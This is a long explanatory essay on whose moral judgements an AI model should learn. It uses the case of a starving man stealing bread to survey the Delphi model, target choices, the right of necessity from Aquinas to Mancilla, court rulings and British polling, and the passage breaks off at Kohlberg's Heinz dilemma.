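# Whose moral judgements should a model learn? Disagreement over when theft is permissible

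## The question and the distinctions it rests on

People ask language models, the programs behind chatbots, moral questions, and researchers have trained some models solely to judge whether an act is right or wrong. These models learn their judgements from people, either from text they wrote or from verdicts researchers paid them to give. Since people disagree about what is right, whoever builds a model has to choose, openly or by default, whose judgements it will learn and how to handle the disagreements. This choice is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into a technical question, how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative question, which values to build in.

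A man with no money, who has not eaten for two days, slips a loaf of bread under his coat and leaves the shop without paying. Anna thinks he did nothing wrong. Ben thinks he did wrong, since the bread was the shopkeeper's, but cannot blame anyone that hungry. Carla thinks he did wrong and blames him, because he could have asked for the loaf or gone to a charity. Each of them asks a model whether the man's act was acceptable.

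The model would contradict itself if it gave each of the three the answer they already favour, so any single answer it gives them all must contradict at least one of them. It could accurately report that people differ, but none of the three asked whether they do.

### Justification and excuse

Anna and Carla disagree about whether the act was wrong. Ben and Carla agree about that but disagree about whether the man is to blame. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, distinguishes the judgement that an act is wrong from the judgement that the agent is to blame for it, and asks what it means morally when one is true without the other. A justified act was not wrong, whereas an excused act was wrong but the agent deserves less blame for it, or none.

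The difference has practical consequences for other people. The encyclopedia article *Excuse* gives the example of a prisoner who escapes. If the escape is justified, it is lawful, and the guards have no right to resist it. If the prisoner has only an excuse, such as duress or personal necessity, the escape is still wrongful and the guards may stop it. Likewise, on Anna's view the shopkeeper has no right to grab the man's arm at the door, while on Ben's view the shopkeeper may hold on to the bread, even if everyone feels sorry for the man.

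The boundary between justification and excuse is not sharp. Suppose the man reasonably but falsely believed that every charity in town had shut. *Justifications and Excuses* notes that philosophers disagree about whether such a mistake gives a person a justification or only an excuse.

Anyone collecting verdicts has to account for this, because the wording of the question determines who appears to agree. Ben gives the same answer as Carla when asked "Was it acceptable?", but may well give the same answer as Anna when asked "Should the police charge him?"

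### How a model learns a verdict

The simplest way to teach a model moral judgements is by example. Researchers collect descriptions of many acts and have an annotator, a person who supplies judgements as data, give a verdict on each. That verdict becomes the label, the answer the model should reproduce. During training, the model produces an answer for each description, and software compares it with the label and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the label more likely next time. After many rounds, the model's answers match most of the labels. If training has gone well, they also match annotators' verdicts on acts that were not in the training data.

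*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a model trained in this way and first presented in 2021. Delphi is far weaker than current chatbots, but its developers documented the whole process, from people's judgements to the model's output. They compiled 1.7 million judgements from existing datasets and used them to train a language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers. Delphi responds "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news". On examples held back from training, its answers matched the annotators' labels 92.8 per cent of the time.

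That score measures agreement with a particular set of people, mostly educated, white crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online) in the United States. The team released the judgements without endorsing them as correct. A model trained on other people's verdicts could agree with those people just as closely and give different answers.

The score also depends on what counts as a match. Delphi sorts acts into good, bad and discretionary (up to the individual). The longer account of the system, *Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), reports that its classifications of described situations matched 80.4 per cent of the labels when all three classes counted separately, and 93.5 per cent when "good" and "discretionary" were merged. About two thirds of the mismatches were therefore between those two classes. The distinction matters in the food case because Anna may think that the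 man was free to take the bread without thinking that he did something admirable.

A single label records only one verdict. If Anna, Ben and Carla all annotate the bread case and the researchers keep the most common answer to "was it acceptable?", the label is "no" and the data omit Anna's view. Jiang and colleagues used such a majority vote, among three people per example, to check the phrases that Delphi produced. Researchers can also exclude disagreement earlier, when they choose which scenarios to ask about. One of Delphi's sources, a dataset called ETHICS, contains only scenarios chosen to be uncontroversial, so it leaves out dilemmas such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

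### Three targets

Training moves a model towards its labels but does not determine what those labels should represent. There are at least three options. Under a *descriptive target*, the model should correctly state what some person or group judges to be right. Under a *normative target*, it should state what is right, regardless of who believes it. Under an *idealised target*, it should state what a person or group would judge to be right if they were better informed and more reflective.

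Each of the three targets can make a different answer correct. Suppose most adults in the man's town judge that he acted wrongly and deserves blame, because they believe that the local food bank turns nobody away. In fact it closed a month ago. If they learned this and thought the matter over, they would still call the act wrong but would excuse him. Suppose also that this judgement would be mistaken, because a starving person is entitled to food that others can spare. A model with a descriptive target should answer that the town blames him. With an idealised target, it should answer that the town would excuse him if it knew about the closure and thought the matter over. With a normative target, it should answer that he did nothing wrong.

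These answers also differ in how anyone could check them. A survey can establish what the town thinks. It can also partly establish what the town would think, since researchers can tell a sample of residents about the food bank and ask again. But no survey can make people fully informed or perfectly reflective. The last supposition, about what a starving person is really entitled to, is a moral claim, and a count of opinions cannot settle it. Gabriel makes the general point using the distinction between facts and values, arguing that what people do or believe does not by itself show what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken.

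The idealised and normative targets can also differ, however well informed a person is. Gabriel describes the idealised target as what a person would want if "rational and informed", and observes, following the philosopher David Hume, that someone can reason well from complete information and still have harmful aims. Carla might learn everything about the man's hunger and care about it no more than before. The normative target is difficult to apply because, in practice, a system can only follow somebody's beliefs about what is right. A developer who wants the model to state the truth about the loaf still has to decide whose opinion is the best evidence of it.

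The wording of a model's answer can leave unclear whether the model is reporting people's moral views or making a moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the descriptive statement "people think abandoning babies is bad" from the prescriptive statement "abandoning babies is bad", and they call their own work descriptive. Yet their model, Delphi, gives answers of the form "it's bad", with no mention of whose opinion that is. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, argues that a system built to issue ethical judgements is normative whatever its makers intend. Social scientists also use "normative" for whatever most people in a population do, which adds to the confusion. As Jiang and colleagues point out, smoking in enclosed spaces was once normative in that sense across much of the world, even though it was harmful.

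### Disagreement, pluralism, relativism and tolerance

The quarrel over the bread invites several conclusions that do not follow from it, or from one another.

Surveys and fieldwork can establish that people disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) reserves the term "descriptive moral relativism" for the much stronger claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and far more important than what the societies agree on. Anna, Ben and Carla's disagreement over one loaf does not establish this, because all three may accept the same rule against theft.

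*Value pluralism* holds that there are several basic values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. A pluralist might say that the man's survival and the shopkeeper's ownership both count, and that no single value explains why. A monist might reply that both count only so far as they contribute to human well-being. One attraction of pluralism is that it makes sense of regret after a correct choice, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) traces to the philosophers Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams. Anna can think that the man was right to take the bread and still regret the shopkeeper's loss, because that loss is of a different kind from what the man gained. A pluralist can still think some moral outlooks are better than others. According to Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, pluralists differ from relativists in holding that there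 are rational limits on what can count as a moral value.

*Moral relativism* is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a culture or a person. "The man acted wrongly" could then be true relative to one society and false relative to another. People often confuse this with the ordinary idea that circumstances matter. Someone who thinks moral truth is the same for everyone can accept that taking bread may be wrong in a town with a well-stocked food bank and permissible in a besieged city. The relativist claims that the correct verdict could change even if the hunger, the shop and the alternatives all stayed the same. Relativists also have to say whose standards count. Agent relativism uses the standards of the man who took the bread, while appraiser relativism uses those of whoever is judging him. The two versions can require opposite answers from a model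 when a user in one country asks about a theft in another.

*Tolerance*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term, means not interfering when others act on moral judgements that one rejects. It is compatible with strong disapproval. *Moral relativism* (Wong 1998) defines a more demanding doctrine, normative relativism, on which it is wrong even to pass judgement on people who live by a different morality. Relativism does not imply tolerance, though many people suppose that it does. If moral truth is relative, "people ought to be tolerant" may itself be true in some societies and false in others. Someone who believes in a single moral truth can also hold that tolerance is part of it.

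A developer looking for a neutral answer can easily confuse these ideas. "People disagree about this" is a statement of fact, while "That depends on your culture" is a disputed philosophical claim that Anna and Carla might both reject.

### Why such a small theft

Nearly everyone accepts the rule against stealing. Gabriel states it almost in passing, and in the same sentence allows for an exception "in very constrained circumstances". The food case is about how far that exception reaches. The shared rule makes the case easier to study than a dispute over abortion, where the two sides may not share a rule. Researchers can also easily vary one detail at a time: how hungry the person is, whether they take a loaf or fill a trolley, whether the shop belongs to a family or a chain, and whether help was available nearby.

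Models have trouble with this kind of variation. Jiang and colleagues note that a bare act such as "stealing" may be simple to judge, but that context complicates the judgement. To test this, they wrote 259 situations of varying complexity, many of them made by adding detail to a simple act. Added context always moved Delphi's answers in the same direction as people's verdicts, but the size of the shift matched only 74.5 per cent of the time. Some of its answers seem to follow a simple rule that necessity can excuse an act. Delphi classed cleaning a toilet bowl with a shirt as bad, but as OK "when you have nothing else to use". However, it also answered that genocide was okay "if it creates jobs", which suggests that it had partly learned how excuses are worded.

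The model had particular difficulty with lawbreaking. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team's example of someone who runs a red light because they are in a hurry, which a model should never accept. Its harder example is "stealing money to feed your hungry children", where people might overlook the offence because the need was so great. A researcher can easily mark an answer to the first case right or wrong, but marking an answer to the second requires deciding whose verdict, or what standard, counts as correct.

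## Arguments and laws on taking food in extreme need

For about five centuries, European scholars who wrote on property agreed that a person in extreme need may take from others what they must have to survive. Philosophers call this the *right of necessity*. In a review of Alejandra Mancilla's 2016 book *The Right of Necessity*, Van Duffel describes how this agreement arose. Twelfth-century theologians at first concluded that it is better to starve than to steal, because Augustine had taught that good intentions cannot justify a sin. Some church lawyers argued instead that everyone could use what they needed before human law created private property, and that extreme need temporarily restores that right. All the major theologians and lawyers came to accept the right of necessity, although they disagreed about its basis and limits. It lost support only in the eighteenth century.

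### Aquinas: the bread becomes his own

The best-known medieval argument that a starving person may take someone else's food is by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), he holds that every theft is a sin but that a starving person who takes food does not commit theft.

Aquinas thinks material things exist to meet human needs. Dividing them among owners is a human arrangement, which he supports because people take more care of what is theirs, keep their affairs in better order and quarrel less. But these advantages justify only a right to manage and distribute goods. Owners should still treat the use of their goods as common and be ready to share them. Human law cannot cancel natural law, so the rich owe the poor whatever they have in excess.

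Aquinas still leaves each owner to decide whom to help, because many people are in need and one loaf cannot feed them all. A person may take food without the owner's permission only when their need is "so manifest and urgent" that they must use whatever is at hand, as when they are in imminent danger and have no other remedy. They may then take it openly or secretly, and it becomes theirs "by reason of that need". Someone else may also take it for them.

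This is a justification, and it supports Anna's verdict that the man who took the loaf did nothing wrong. But it applies only when the need is urgent. Aquinas considers a church rule that imposed three weeks' penance on anyone who stole food, clothing or an animal because of hunger or nakedness, and replies that the rule covers cases without urgent need. So hunger alone is not enough, and two days without food may not be either. Aquinas does not discuss repayment here, but his reasoning seems to imply that the man owes nothing, because the loaf was already his.

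*Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas* (2023) argues that calling the act "not theft" is the only way to reconcile a set of intuitive norms about keeping and taking, and not a verbal trick to save the rule against stealing. The label affects what the shopkeeper can claim. If the man's need merely outweighed the shopkeeper's right to the loaf, the shopkeeper would still have that right and might have a claim to payment. But a shopkeeper who snatches the loaf back is taking the man's property if the loaf has become the man's.

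The doctrine is still Catholic teaching. An America Magazine article on looting in Port-au-Prince quotes a Second Vatican Council document that gives a person in extreme necessity the right to take what they need from the riches of others.

### Grotius and Pufendorf: what the owners agreed to

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius reached a similar conclusion by asking what people agreed to when they introduced property. In *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of his treatise on war and peace, Grotius (1625) supposes that people at first took what they needed from a common stock. As their numbers and wants grew, sharing became inconvenient, and they agreed, openly or tacitly, that each could keep what they had taken possession of. Grotius thinks it reasonable to assume that they meant to depart as little as possible from natural fairness, and so would have kept the old right of use in extreme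 necessity. He finds the same exception in the accepted customs that passengers on a ship running out of food must pool their provisions and that people may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading.

Grotius sets three limits. The needy person must first try everything else, including appealing to a magistrate and asking the owner. They may not take from an owner who is in equal need, because the owner then has the better claim. And they must return what they took, or its equivalent, whenever they can. If Carla is right that the man could have asked for the loaf or gone to a charity, then he was wrong to take it even by Grotius's standard.

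The duty to repay needs explaining, since people do not normally pay for exercising a right. Grotius answers that the needy person had only a permission that lasted as long as the necessity, not a full right. *Grotius on Property and the Right of Necessity* (2018) notes that the view that one may use another's property to escape serious harm but should then compensate the owner is widely accepted, but has proved surprisingly hard to justify.

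Later in the seventeenth century, the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf accepted Grotius's conclusion but not his argument. Mancilla's essay *Samuel Pufendorf and the Right of Necessity* (2012) sets out three objections he raised. If necessity revives a state in which everything is open to everyone, the strong can take from people who are just as hungry. Repayment makes no sense if the taker only used what was common. And "idle knaves" could live off other people's work. Grotius had explicitly ruled out taking from the equally needy and had given a reason for repayment, so the first two objections succeed only if his theory cannot support those limits. The third identifies a real difference between the two men, because Grotius does not require the needy person to be blameless.

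Pufendorf starts instead from self-preservation. He argues that people cannot help trying to stay alive, and that lawmakers know this and aim at people's safety, so a general law against theft should be read as not covering someone who would otherwise die. He adds that the owner has a duty of charity. This is normally an "imperfect" duty, one that people ought to fulfil but that nobody may force on them. Extreme need makes it enforceable, through a magistrate or, if there is no time, by seizing the food. The owner must have plenty, and the taker must intend to repay, must not be to blame for their plight, and must have tried every fairer course, including offering to work for the food.

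Salter argues in *Grotius and Pufendorf on the right of necessity* that Pufendorf rejected Grotius's theory but failed to replace it. If the poor have no strict right to the surplus of the rich, it is hard to see how hunger could entitle them to take it by force, but if they do have one, the owner's right was never complete. Mancilla defends Pufendorf by accepting that the owner's right was never complete. On this defence, property is a human institution for preventing conflict and encouraging work, so the right to what one needs to stay alive comes before it. An owner who refuses to help loses only the particular thing needed, and only to the person who needs it. Mancilla still finds an unresolved tension in Pufendorf's theory, because it lets owners judge whether a needy person deserves help, which leaves the starving dependent on the people who have just refused them.

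### Kant: unpunishable but still wrong

Kant, in *The Science of Right*, denies that there is a right of necessity. His example is a shipwrecked person who saves himself by pushing someone else off a plank. Kant thinks no criminal law could deter this, because the threat of execution is uncertain while drowning is certain, so a court should not punish the survivor. But he argues that jurists mistake this exemption from punishment for lawfulness. In his view the survivor can still be condemned, because "there cannot be a necessity that could make what is wrong lawful".

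This is harsher than Ben's verdict on the loaf, which excuses the man: Kant's survivor may deserve blame, and escapes only punishment.

In Kant's example the victim loses his life, so applying the argument to the theft of food takes some inference. The point about deterrence applies only if the hungry person faces almost certain death. A fine might well deter a man who has missed two days' meals, in which case Kant's reason for not punishing him disappears. The general principle that necessity never makes a wrong lawful is easier to apply, but it does not settle whether a starving man who takes a loaf does wrong. Aquinas could accept the principle, since he thinks theft is always a sin, but he would deny that the man commits theft. To conclude that the man acts wrongly, a Kantian has to show that the shopkeeper still has a right to the loaf despite the man's hunger.

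Marey argues in *A Kantian Critique of Grotius* that an original common possession of the earth, as Grotius understood it, is a poor foundation for the rights of people in extreme need, including refugees. A Kantian can accept this objection and still look for a better defence of those rights.

### Mancilla: a right for the poor today

Modern philosophers have written much more about what the rich owe the poor than about what the poor may do for themselves. Mancilla (2012), in *Noncivil Disobedience and the Right of Necessity*, addresses the second question with a social contract argument. People have reason to accept rules of property because everyone is better off with them than without them. That reason fails for someone whom the rules would leave to starve, and nobody can reasonably expect that person to obey. People agreeing on the rules would therefore allow an exception, but only under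 strict conditions. The need must threaten the person's subsistence, they must not have caused it themselves, they must not take from anyone equally or almost equally needy, and taking must be a last resort. When these conditions hold, the person may use force if the owner refuses. Unlike Grotius and Pufendorf, Mancilla does not make repayment a condition.

Mancilla's main example is a drought in Paraguay in early 2012. It destroyed the subsistence crops of indigenous communities with about 110,000 members, while large agricultural companies nearby continued to export soybeans for animal feed and biofuel. She argues that the small farmers could rightly have stopped the trucks and taken the beans. She considers the objection that this would have been futile, given how violently the authorities had put down earlier protests. She replies that people facing starvation have little to lose, and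 that even prison would give them shelter and two meals a day. She thinks some shoplifting could meet the same conditions.

According to Van Duffel, the 2016 book extends the right to cover money or land that would enable a person to obtain food, and lasting poverty as well as sudden emergencies. Van Duffel lists three conditions from the book: the need is basic, the taking violates no equally important moral interest, and it is a last resort. Innocence is not on the list, so a man who had gambled away his wages could meet these conditions, though he would fail the test in the 2012 article. In *Necessity Knows No Borders*, Mancilla applies the right to people who enter another country illegally to subsist.

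A right this broad is hard to apply because the taker may not know whether the loss will leave the owner hungry, and the owner may not know whether the taker is desperate. Mancilla also suggests that owners have a duty not to make necessary goods inaccessible. Van Duffel asks whether someone in an area with many burglaries would then have to leave their door unlocked, since some burglars may be stealing out of need.

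### A life against a loaf

Consequentialists judge acts, or the rules that permit them, by their results. Their simplest argument for taking the loaf is that it costs the shop very little and may save a life. Dean (2024), in *Is it OK to steal during a cost of living crisis?*, accepts this reasoning for people in mortal peril, provided they have no other ethical option. Under that condition, someone with a nearby food bank willing to help should go there first.

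Dean also gives the consequentialist case against stealing. One theft makes little difference, but thefts add up, and supermarkets raise prices to cover them, so everyone pays more, including people who are poorer than the thief. Anyone who justifies their own theft also gives others the same justification. Grotius quotes an older argument of this kind from the Roman writer Cicero, who asked whether a wise man dying of hunger could take food from a man who was good for nothing. Cicero answered no, because nobody's life matters enough to justify breaking a general rule that keeps everyone safe.

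Unlike the argument for taking food, which compares two acts, the argument against it compares two rules. Even when comparing rules, the price of the food cannot settle the matter. Suppose that permitting theft in extreme hunger saved one life for every ten thousand unnecessary thefts, each of food worth four euros. The unnecessary thefts would cost shops 40,000 euros, which is not much for a life. An opponent of the permission has to point to larger harms, such as violent confrontations or shops closing in poor areas, or argue that it would save almost nobody because hungry people can nearly always find food lawfully. Both are factual claims that may be true in some places and false in others. A great deal also depends on whether people would respect a narrow exception when judging their own need.

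### Two courts

In *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971), the English Court of Appeal rejected a plea of necessity from people in desperate need of housing who had moved into empty houses owned by a London council. Lord Denning, one of the judges, compared them to a starving man who enters a house and takes food to stay alive. He said English law holds that man guilty of theft because, if hunger excused stealing, all kinds of disorder would follow and people would imagine or invent a need. "Necessity would open a door which no man could shut," he said. In his view, the hungry and the homeless had to rely on charity and the authorities.

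Denning did accept that people may interfere with property in great and imminent danger, and cited a case in which passengers threw cargo off a barge to save themselves in a storm. He also accepted that people may pull down a house to stop a fire, an example Grotius had used to support a right to take food. One possible reason to treat fire and hunger differently is that everyone can see a fire and it soon ends, whereas hunger is easy to fake and may return the next day. The court made a related point about the squatters, whose lack of housing was "an obstinate and longstanding state of affairs" and not a sudden emergency.

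The court treated the squatters' need as neither a justification nor an excuse, and Denning took the same view of hunger. The case was about housing, so his remarks on food did not decide it, but he presented them as established law. Lower courts have been similarly strict. The Conversation's *Is it really criminal to steal food when you're destitute?* reports that magistrates fined Louisa Sewell £328.75 for stealing a four-pack of Mars bars in Kidderminster. Her solicitor said she had lost her benefits and had not eaten for days.

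Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, reached the opposite result in 2016. Roman Ostriakov, a homeless Ukrainian man of 30, had paid for a packet of breadsticks in a Genoa supermarket while hiding sausages and cheese worth about four euros. According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, the lower courts sentenced him to six months in prison and a fine, and a prosecutor then asked for a lesser conviction for attempted theft. The Court of Cassation instead annulled the conviction. Blitz Quotidiano quotes its ruling that Ostriakov took a small amount of food to meet an "immediate and essential need" to eat, so he acted in a state of necessity and committed no offence.

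That conclusion reads like a justification. Article 54 of the Italian penal code is less clear, since it provides that a person compelled to act by necessity is "not punishable". Kant could accept that wording and still call the act wrong. *Lo stato di necessità scusante*, an Italian study of necessity as an excuse, observes that older law connected necessity mainly with theft but gave it no clear legal basis. The exception may really have been a limit on the right of property, which is close to Aquinas's view.

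The exception the court recognised in the ruling is narrow. The court later upheld the conviction of a woman who took 82 euros' worth of parmesan in Turin to resell it, and Blitz Quotidiano reports that the availability of charity counted against her. In a case about illegally tapped electricity, Blitz Quotidiano quotes the court's general test, which requires a present danger of serious harm to a person that only the offence can avert. Economic need does not qualify if the person can meet it lawfully. Some commentators read the ruling too broadly, including Colucci (2016), who suggested in *Fabrizio De Andrè convence al Tribunal de Casación* that the judges had agreed with a singer's line that it is a crime not to steal when one is hungry.

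### Where the positions divide

The man who took the loaf after two days without food is hungry but probably not about to die. Aquinas's standard of imminent danger may exclude him, while the Italian court's "immediate" need to eat could include him. If he has been poor for years, his claim is stronger under Mancilla's later view, but the court in Southwark treated long-standing need as a reason to refuse the defence.

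Everyone who accepts the right treats taking as a last resort, but they disagree about what the man must try first. Pufendorf would expect him to beg, promise repayment and offer to work. Dean would send him to a food bank. Denning trusted that charity would provide, so in his view it would not help the man to prove that every charity had turned him away.

The shopkeeper's circumstances also matter. A supermarket chain can spare a loaf under any of these theories, but a family shop close to bankruptcy has no real surplus, so Aquinas's argument about what the rich owe gives the man little support. Grotius would still let him take the loaf if the family were not equally desperate, but would require him to pay for it later.

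Even if a model asked the user about all of these facts, its answer would still depend on a view of what property is for. If property exists to meet human needs, or if people accept it only because it benefits everyone, someone it leaves to starve has little obligation to respect it. If its main purpose is to protect people from others who think their own need is greater, letting people judge for themselves when need justifies taking defeats that purpose. Whether or not this dispute has a correct answer, a developer who chooses a normative target has to pick one of these views, or some way of deciding between them, before the model can tell Anna, Ben and Carla whether the man did wrong.

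## How people in one country differ over stealing food

A developer who chooses a descriptive target can start by asking people for their verdicts, without deciding what property is for. The polling company YouGov has done this in Britain several times. Its *33% of Britons have witnessed shoplifting in the last 12 months* reports the latest of these polls, run some time after October 2024. Of the respondents, 47 per cent said that it can be acceptable for a starving person to shoplift food, and 45 per cent said that it cannot. Neither answer has a majority that a developer could train a model to report as the British view.

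Respondents in the same poll largely agreed about theft in general but disagreed about which circumstances justify an exception. Seventy-four per cent called shoplifting a very or fairly serious crime, and only 3 per cent thought shoplifting luxury goods could be acceptable.

### Need, goods and owner

YouGov asked about the same eight situations as in its October 2024 poll, which is described in YouGov's *Three quarters of Britons say shoplifting is being handled badly by police*. The earlier poll had 2,150 respondents, according to Asian Trader's trade-press report *Brits divided on acceptability of shoplifting amid rising retail crime*. The table gives the percentage who said shoplifting can be acceptable in each situation.

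| Situation | October 2024 | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| Food, if you are starving | 51 | 47 |
| Baby products, if you are a parent who cannot afford them | 44 | 39 |
| Food, if you cannot afford it | 40 | 36 |
| Toiletries, if you cannot afford them | 30 | 29 |
| Clothes, if you cannot afford them | 20 | 17 |
| From a large company | 19 | 17 |
| Luxury goods | 3 | 3 |
| From a small company | 3 | 2 |

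In both polls, acceptance was 11 points lower when the person merely could not afford food than when they were starving. Many respondents, like Aquinas and Grotius, seem to require urgent need as well as poverty. Acceptance also varied across four situations in which the person cannot afford the item, ranging in the later poll from 39 per cent for baby products to 17 per cent for clothes. It may be slightly higher for baby products than for food because the parent is stealing for someone who cannot fend for themselves, though YouGov did not ask people for their reasons.

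Respondents were much more likely to accept shoplifting from a large company (17 per cent) than from a small one (2 per cent), but these two answers are harder to interpret. A starving person who shoplifts food has to take it from some company, so anyone who accepts that theft should also agree that shoplifting from a large or a small company can be acceptable. Yet 47 per cent accepted the starving case, while at most 19 per cent accepted theft from either size of company. At least 28 per cent of respondents must have assumed that the thief in the company questions had no special need, although YouGov had not said so.

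People presumably filled in the details of the starving case in the same way, since YouGov did not say whether the person had tried a food bank or how long they had gone without food. It also asked only whether the theft *can* be acceptable, so Carla could say yes with a besieged city in mind and still condemn the man who took the loaf. The 47 per cent would accept some theft of this kind, but some of them may not accept his.

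The polls also don't separate people who excuse the man, as Ben does, from people who blame him, as Carla does, because YouGov asked about punishment only for shoplifting in general. In October 2024, 47 per cent favoured community service, 30 per cent prison and 14 per cent a fine. Among Conservative and Reform UK voters, 47 per cent chose prison, compared with under a quarter of Labour and Liberal Democrat voters.

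Acceptance of the starving case fell by four points between the two polls. With about 2,000 people in each sample, chance could easily produce a difference of up to three points, so opinion may have hardened slightly. Several other figures also fell, but this adds less support than it might seem, because the same people answered all the questions in each poll. A sample that happened to include more people with strict views would lower most of the figures at once.

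Age makes a much bigger difference. In October 2024, YouGov found that 80 per cent of 18 to 24-year-olds thought it acceptable for a starving person to steal food, compared with 35 per cent of people aged 65 and over. The majority label would therefore be "acceptable" if the annotators were young and "unacceptable" if they were old. A single poll cannot show whether people become stricter as they age or this generation will stay lenient.

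YouGov's *Shoplifting survey results* (2020), an earlier and larger survey of 6,389 adults, gives some idea of what the age groups disagree about. 40 per cent of 18 to 24-year-olds said that shoplifting can be acceptable under certain circumstances, compared with 12 per cent of people aged 55 and over. YouGov then asked those who had said so which circumstances they meant. Among them, 92 per cent of the older group and 83 per cent of the younger group chose starvation, but only 8 per cent of the older group accepted stealing from a large business, compared with 25 per cent of the younger.

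### How the question changes the answer

On 30 April 2024, less than six months before the October poll, YouGov (2024) asked 3,030 adults whether it can or cannot ever be acceptable for people who cannot afford "basic food or essentials" to shoplift them. YouGov published the results, 24, 61 and 14 per cent, without labels. If the figures follow the order of the question, 24 per cent said it can be acceptable, 61 per cent said it cannot, and 14 per cent did not know. The opposite reading is hard to believe, because it would mean that more people accepted theft by someone short of money in April than accepted theft by someone starving in October.

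On the likelier reading, acceptance was 16 points lower than the 40 per cent that YouGov found in October for food a person cannot afford. The word "essentials" may explain part of the gap. It also covers things like toiletries, so someone who would excuse stealing bread but not shampoo might say no. The October respondents also judged a range of situations, which may have encouraged them to draw finer distinctions. Some people may have changed their minds in between.

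The 2020 survey produced an even lower figure, about 19 per cent of all adults. In response to an initial general question, 73 per cent said that deliberate shoplifting is never acceptable. Only the 21 per cent who answered "under certain circumstances" went on to a list that included starvation, and 88 per cent of them ticked it. When YouGov put the starving case to all respondents in October 2024, 51 per cent accepted it.

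The format of the questions could explain much of the difference between those two surveys, though perhaps not all of it, since they were nearly five years apart. A person asked about shoplifting in general probably pictures a teenager pocketing make-up, and says "never" without thinking of anyone starving. In 2020, the pollsters did not go on to ask people who gave that answer about hunger. A developer could cite either survey as the British view of stealing food out of hunger. Using the first would train a model to answer that a large majority condemns the theft, while using the second would train it to answer that a slim majority accepts it.

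### Are poorer people more lenient?

The British figures give little support to the idea that people with little money judge a hungry thief more kindly. The 2020 survey groups people by social grade, which is based on occupation. In both the higher grades (professional, managerial and clerical workers) and the lower ones (manual workers and people without work), 73 per cent said that shoplifting is never acceptable. Among the unemployed the figure was 61 per cent, but the survey included only 220 of them, and they may be younger than average. Full-time students were more lenient still, at 47 per cent.

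Pitesa and Thau (2014), in *A lack of material resources causes harsher moral judgments*, give a reason to expect poorer people to judge harmful acts more harshly rather than more leniently. A rich person can easily replace a stolen phone, while a poor person may have to go without one. Poorer people therefore have more to fear from others' harmful acts.

Pitesa and Thau first tested this on 85,475 responses to the World Values Survey from 56 countries, in which people rate how justifiable various acts are on a ten-point scale. They averaged the ratings of eight acts, including lying and cheating on taxes. People with lower incomes judged these acts more harshly, even after the researchers adjusted for education, occupation, social class, religiosity and race. But the effect was tiny. Each step down a ten-step income scale made the average judgement about 0.012 points harsher, so the poorest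 and the richest differed by about a tenth of a point.

They then ran an experiment with 203 people recruited online and analysed the responses of 199. Participants reported their monthly income by choosing one of eleven brackets. For half of them the top bracket was "over $500,000", so most ticked a box near the bottom. For the others it was "over $500", so most ticked one near the top. This made the first group feel poorer. Participants then rated how wrong certain acts were on a seven-point scale. Those who felt poorer judged harmful acts more harshly, at 6.36 on average compared with 5.91. They were no harsher about acts that broke a convention without hurting anyone, such as eating a steak with one's hands in a fancy restaurant. A questionnaire completed before the ratings suggested that feeling vulnerable explained the difference.

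A second set of experiments seems to point the other way. *Financial Deprivation Selectively Shifts Moral Standards and Compromises Moral Decisions* begins with a pilot survey of 124 Americans. Most said that being short of money does not excuse immoral conduct and that they would not treat offenders more leniently for it. The researchers then made some people feel worse off than their peers and asked them to sentence offenders.

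In one experiment, 96 participants listed either two or ten ways in which they were worse off than others. Listing two is easy and leaves people feeling poor, while those who struggle to think of ten tend to conclude that they are not doing so badly. Each participant then sentenced four people, two of whom were short of money, for offences such as stealing money or overstating expenses on a tax return. Participants who felt poor gave the two poor offenders lighter sentences than the other two, while participants who did not feel poor treated both pairs alike.

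The same pattern appeared in another experiment, in which 235 people wrote about a time when they had been worse or better off than their peers. Those who felt poor and had sentenced poor offenders were also more willing to say that deprivation can excuse wrongdoing. The researchers conclude that a change in moral standards partly explains the lighter sentences. But participants stated their standards after sentencing the offenders, so some may have adjusted their standards to fit the sentences they had just given.

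The two sets of findings are compatible because the offenders differ. None of the offenders in Pitesa and Thau's experiment acted out of need. One threw a steak in a stranger's face, for example, and another hit the Prime Minister of Australia. Someone who feels poor can easily imagine being the victim and has no particular reason to sympathise with the attacker. In the sentencing experiments, people who felt poor were more lenient only towards offenders who were poor themselves, and feeling poor did not reliably change how severely people sentenced offenders overall.

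The two studies also measured different things. Pitesa and Thau asked how wrong an act was, while the sentencing experiments asked how severely to punish it. Ben could give the hungry man the lightest sentence available and still say the man did wrong. When the researchers asked a separate group how fair it was for the offenders to commit their crimes, people who felt poor rated the poor offenders' crimes as fairer than the other offenders' (3.31 compared with 2.87 out of 12), but still rated both as largely unfair.

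If both explanations are right, a poor person has an extra reason to sympathise with the needy man who took the loaf, but also an extra reason to worry about the shopkeeper. Which reason weighs more might depend on whether the shop belongs to a supermarket chain or to a neighbour who is also struggling, but neither paper tested this. Pitesa and Thau warn that their theory may not extend to dilemmas in which every option does some harm. The sentencing experiments also made participants feel only briefly worse off than others, which differs from years of poverty. The identical British figures for higher and lower social grades could mean that the two effects cancel out, or that neither matters much outside the laboratory.

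### The reasons behind a verdict

People who give the same verdict may have different reasons. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg built a theory of moral development on this observation. In his best-known example, a woman is dying and doctors think one drug might save her. The druggist who discovered it pays $200 for the radium it contains and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000. The druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks into the laboratory and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done this, and why.

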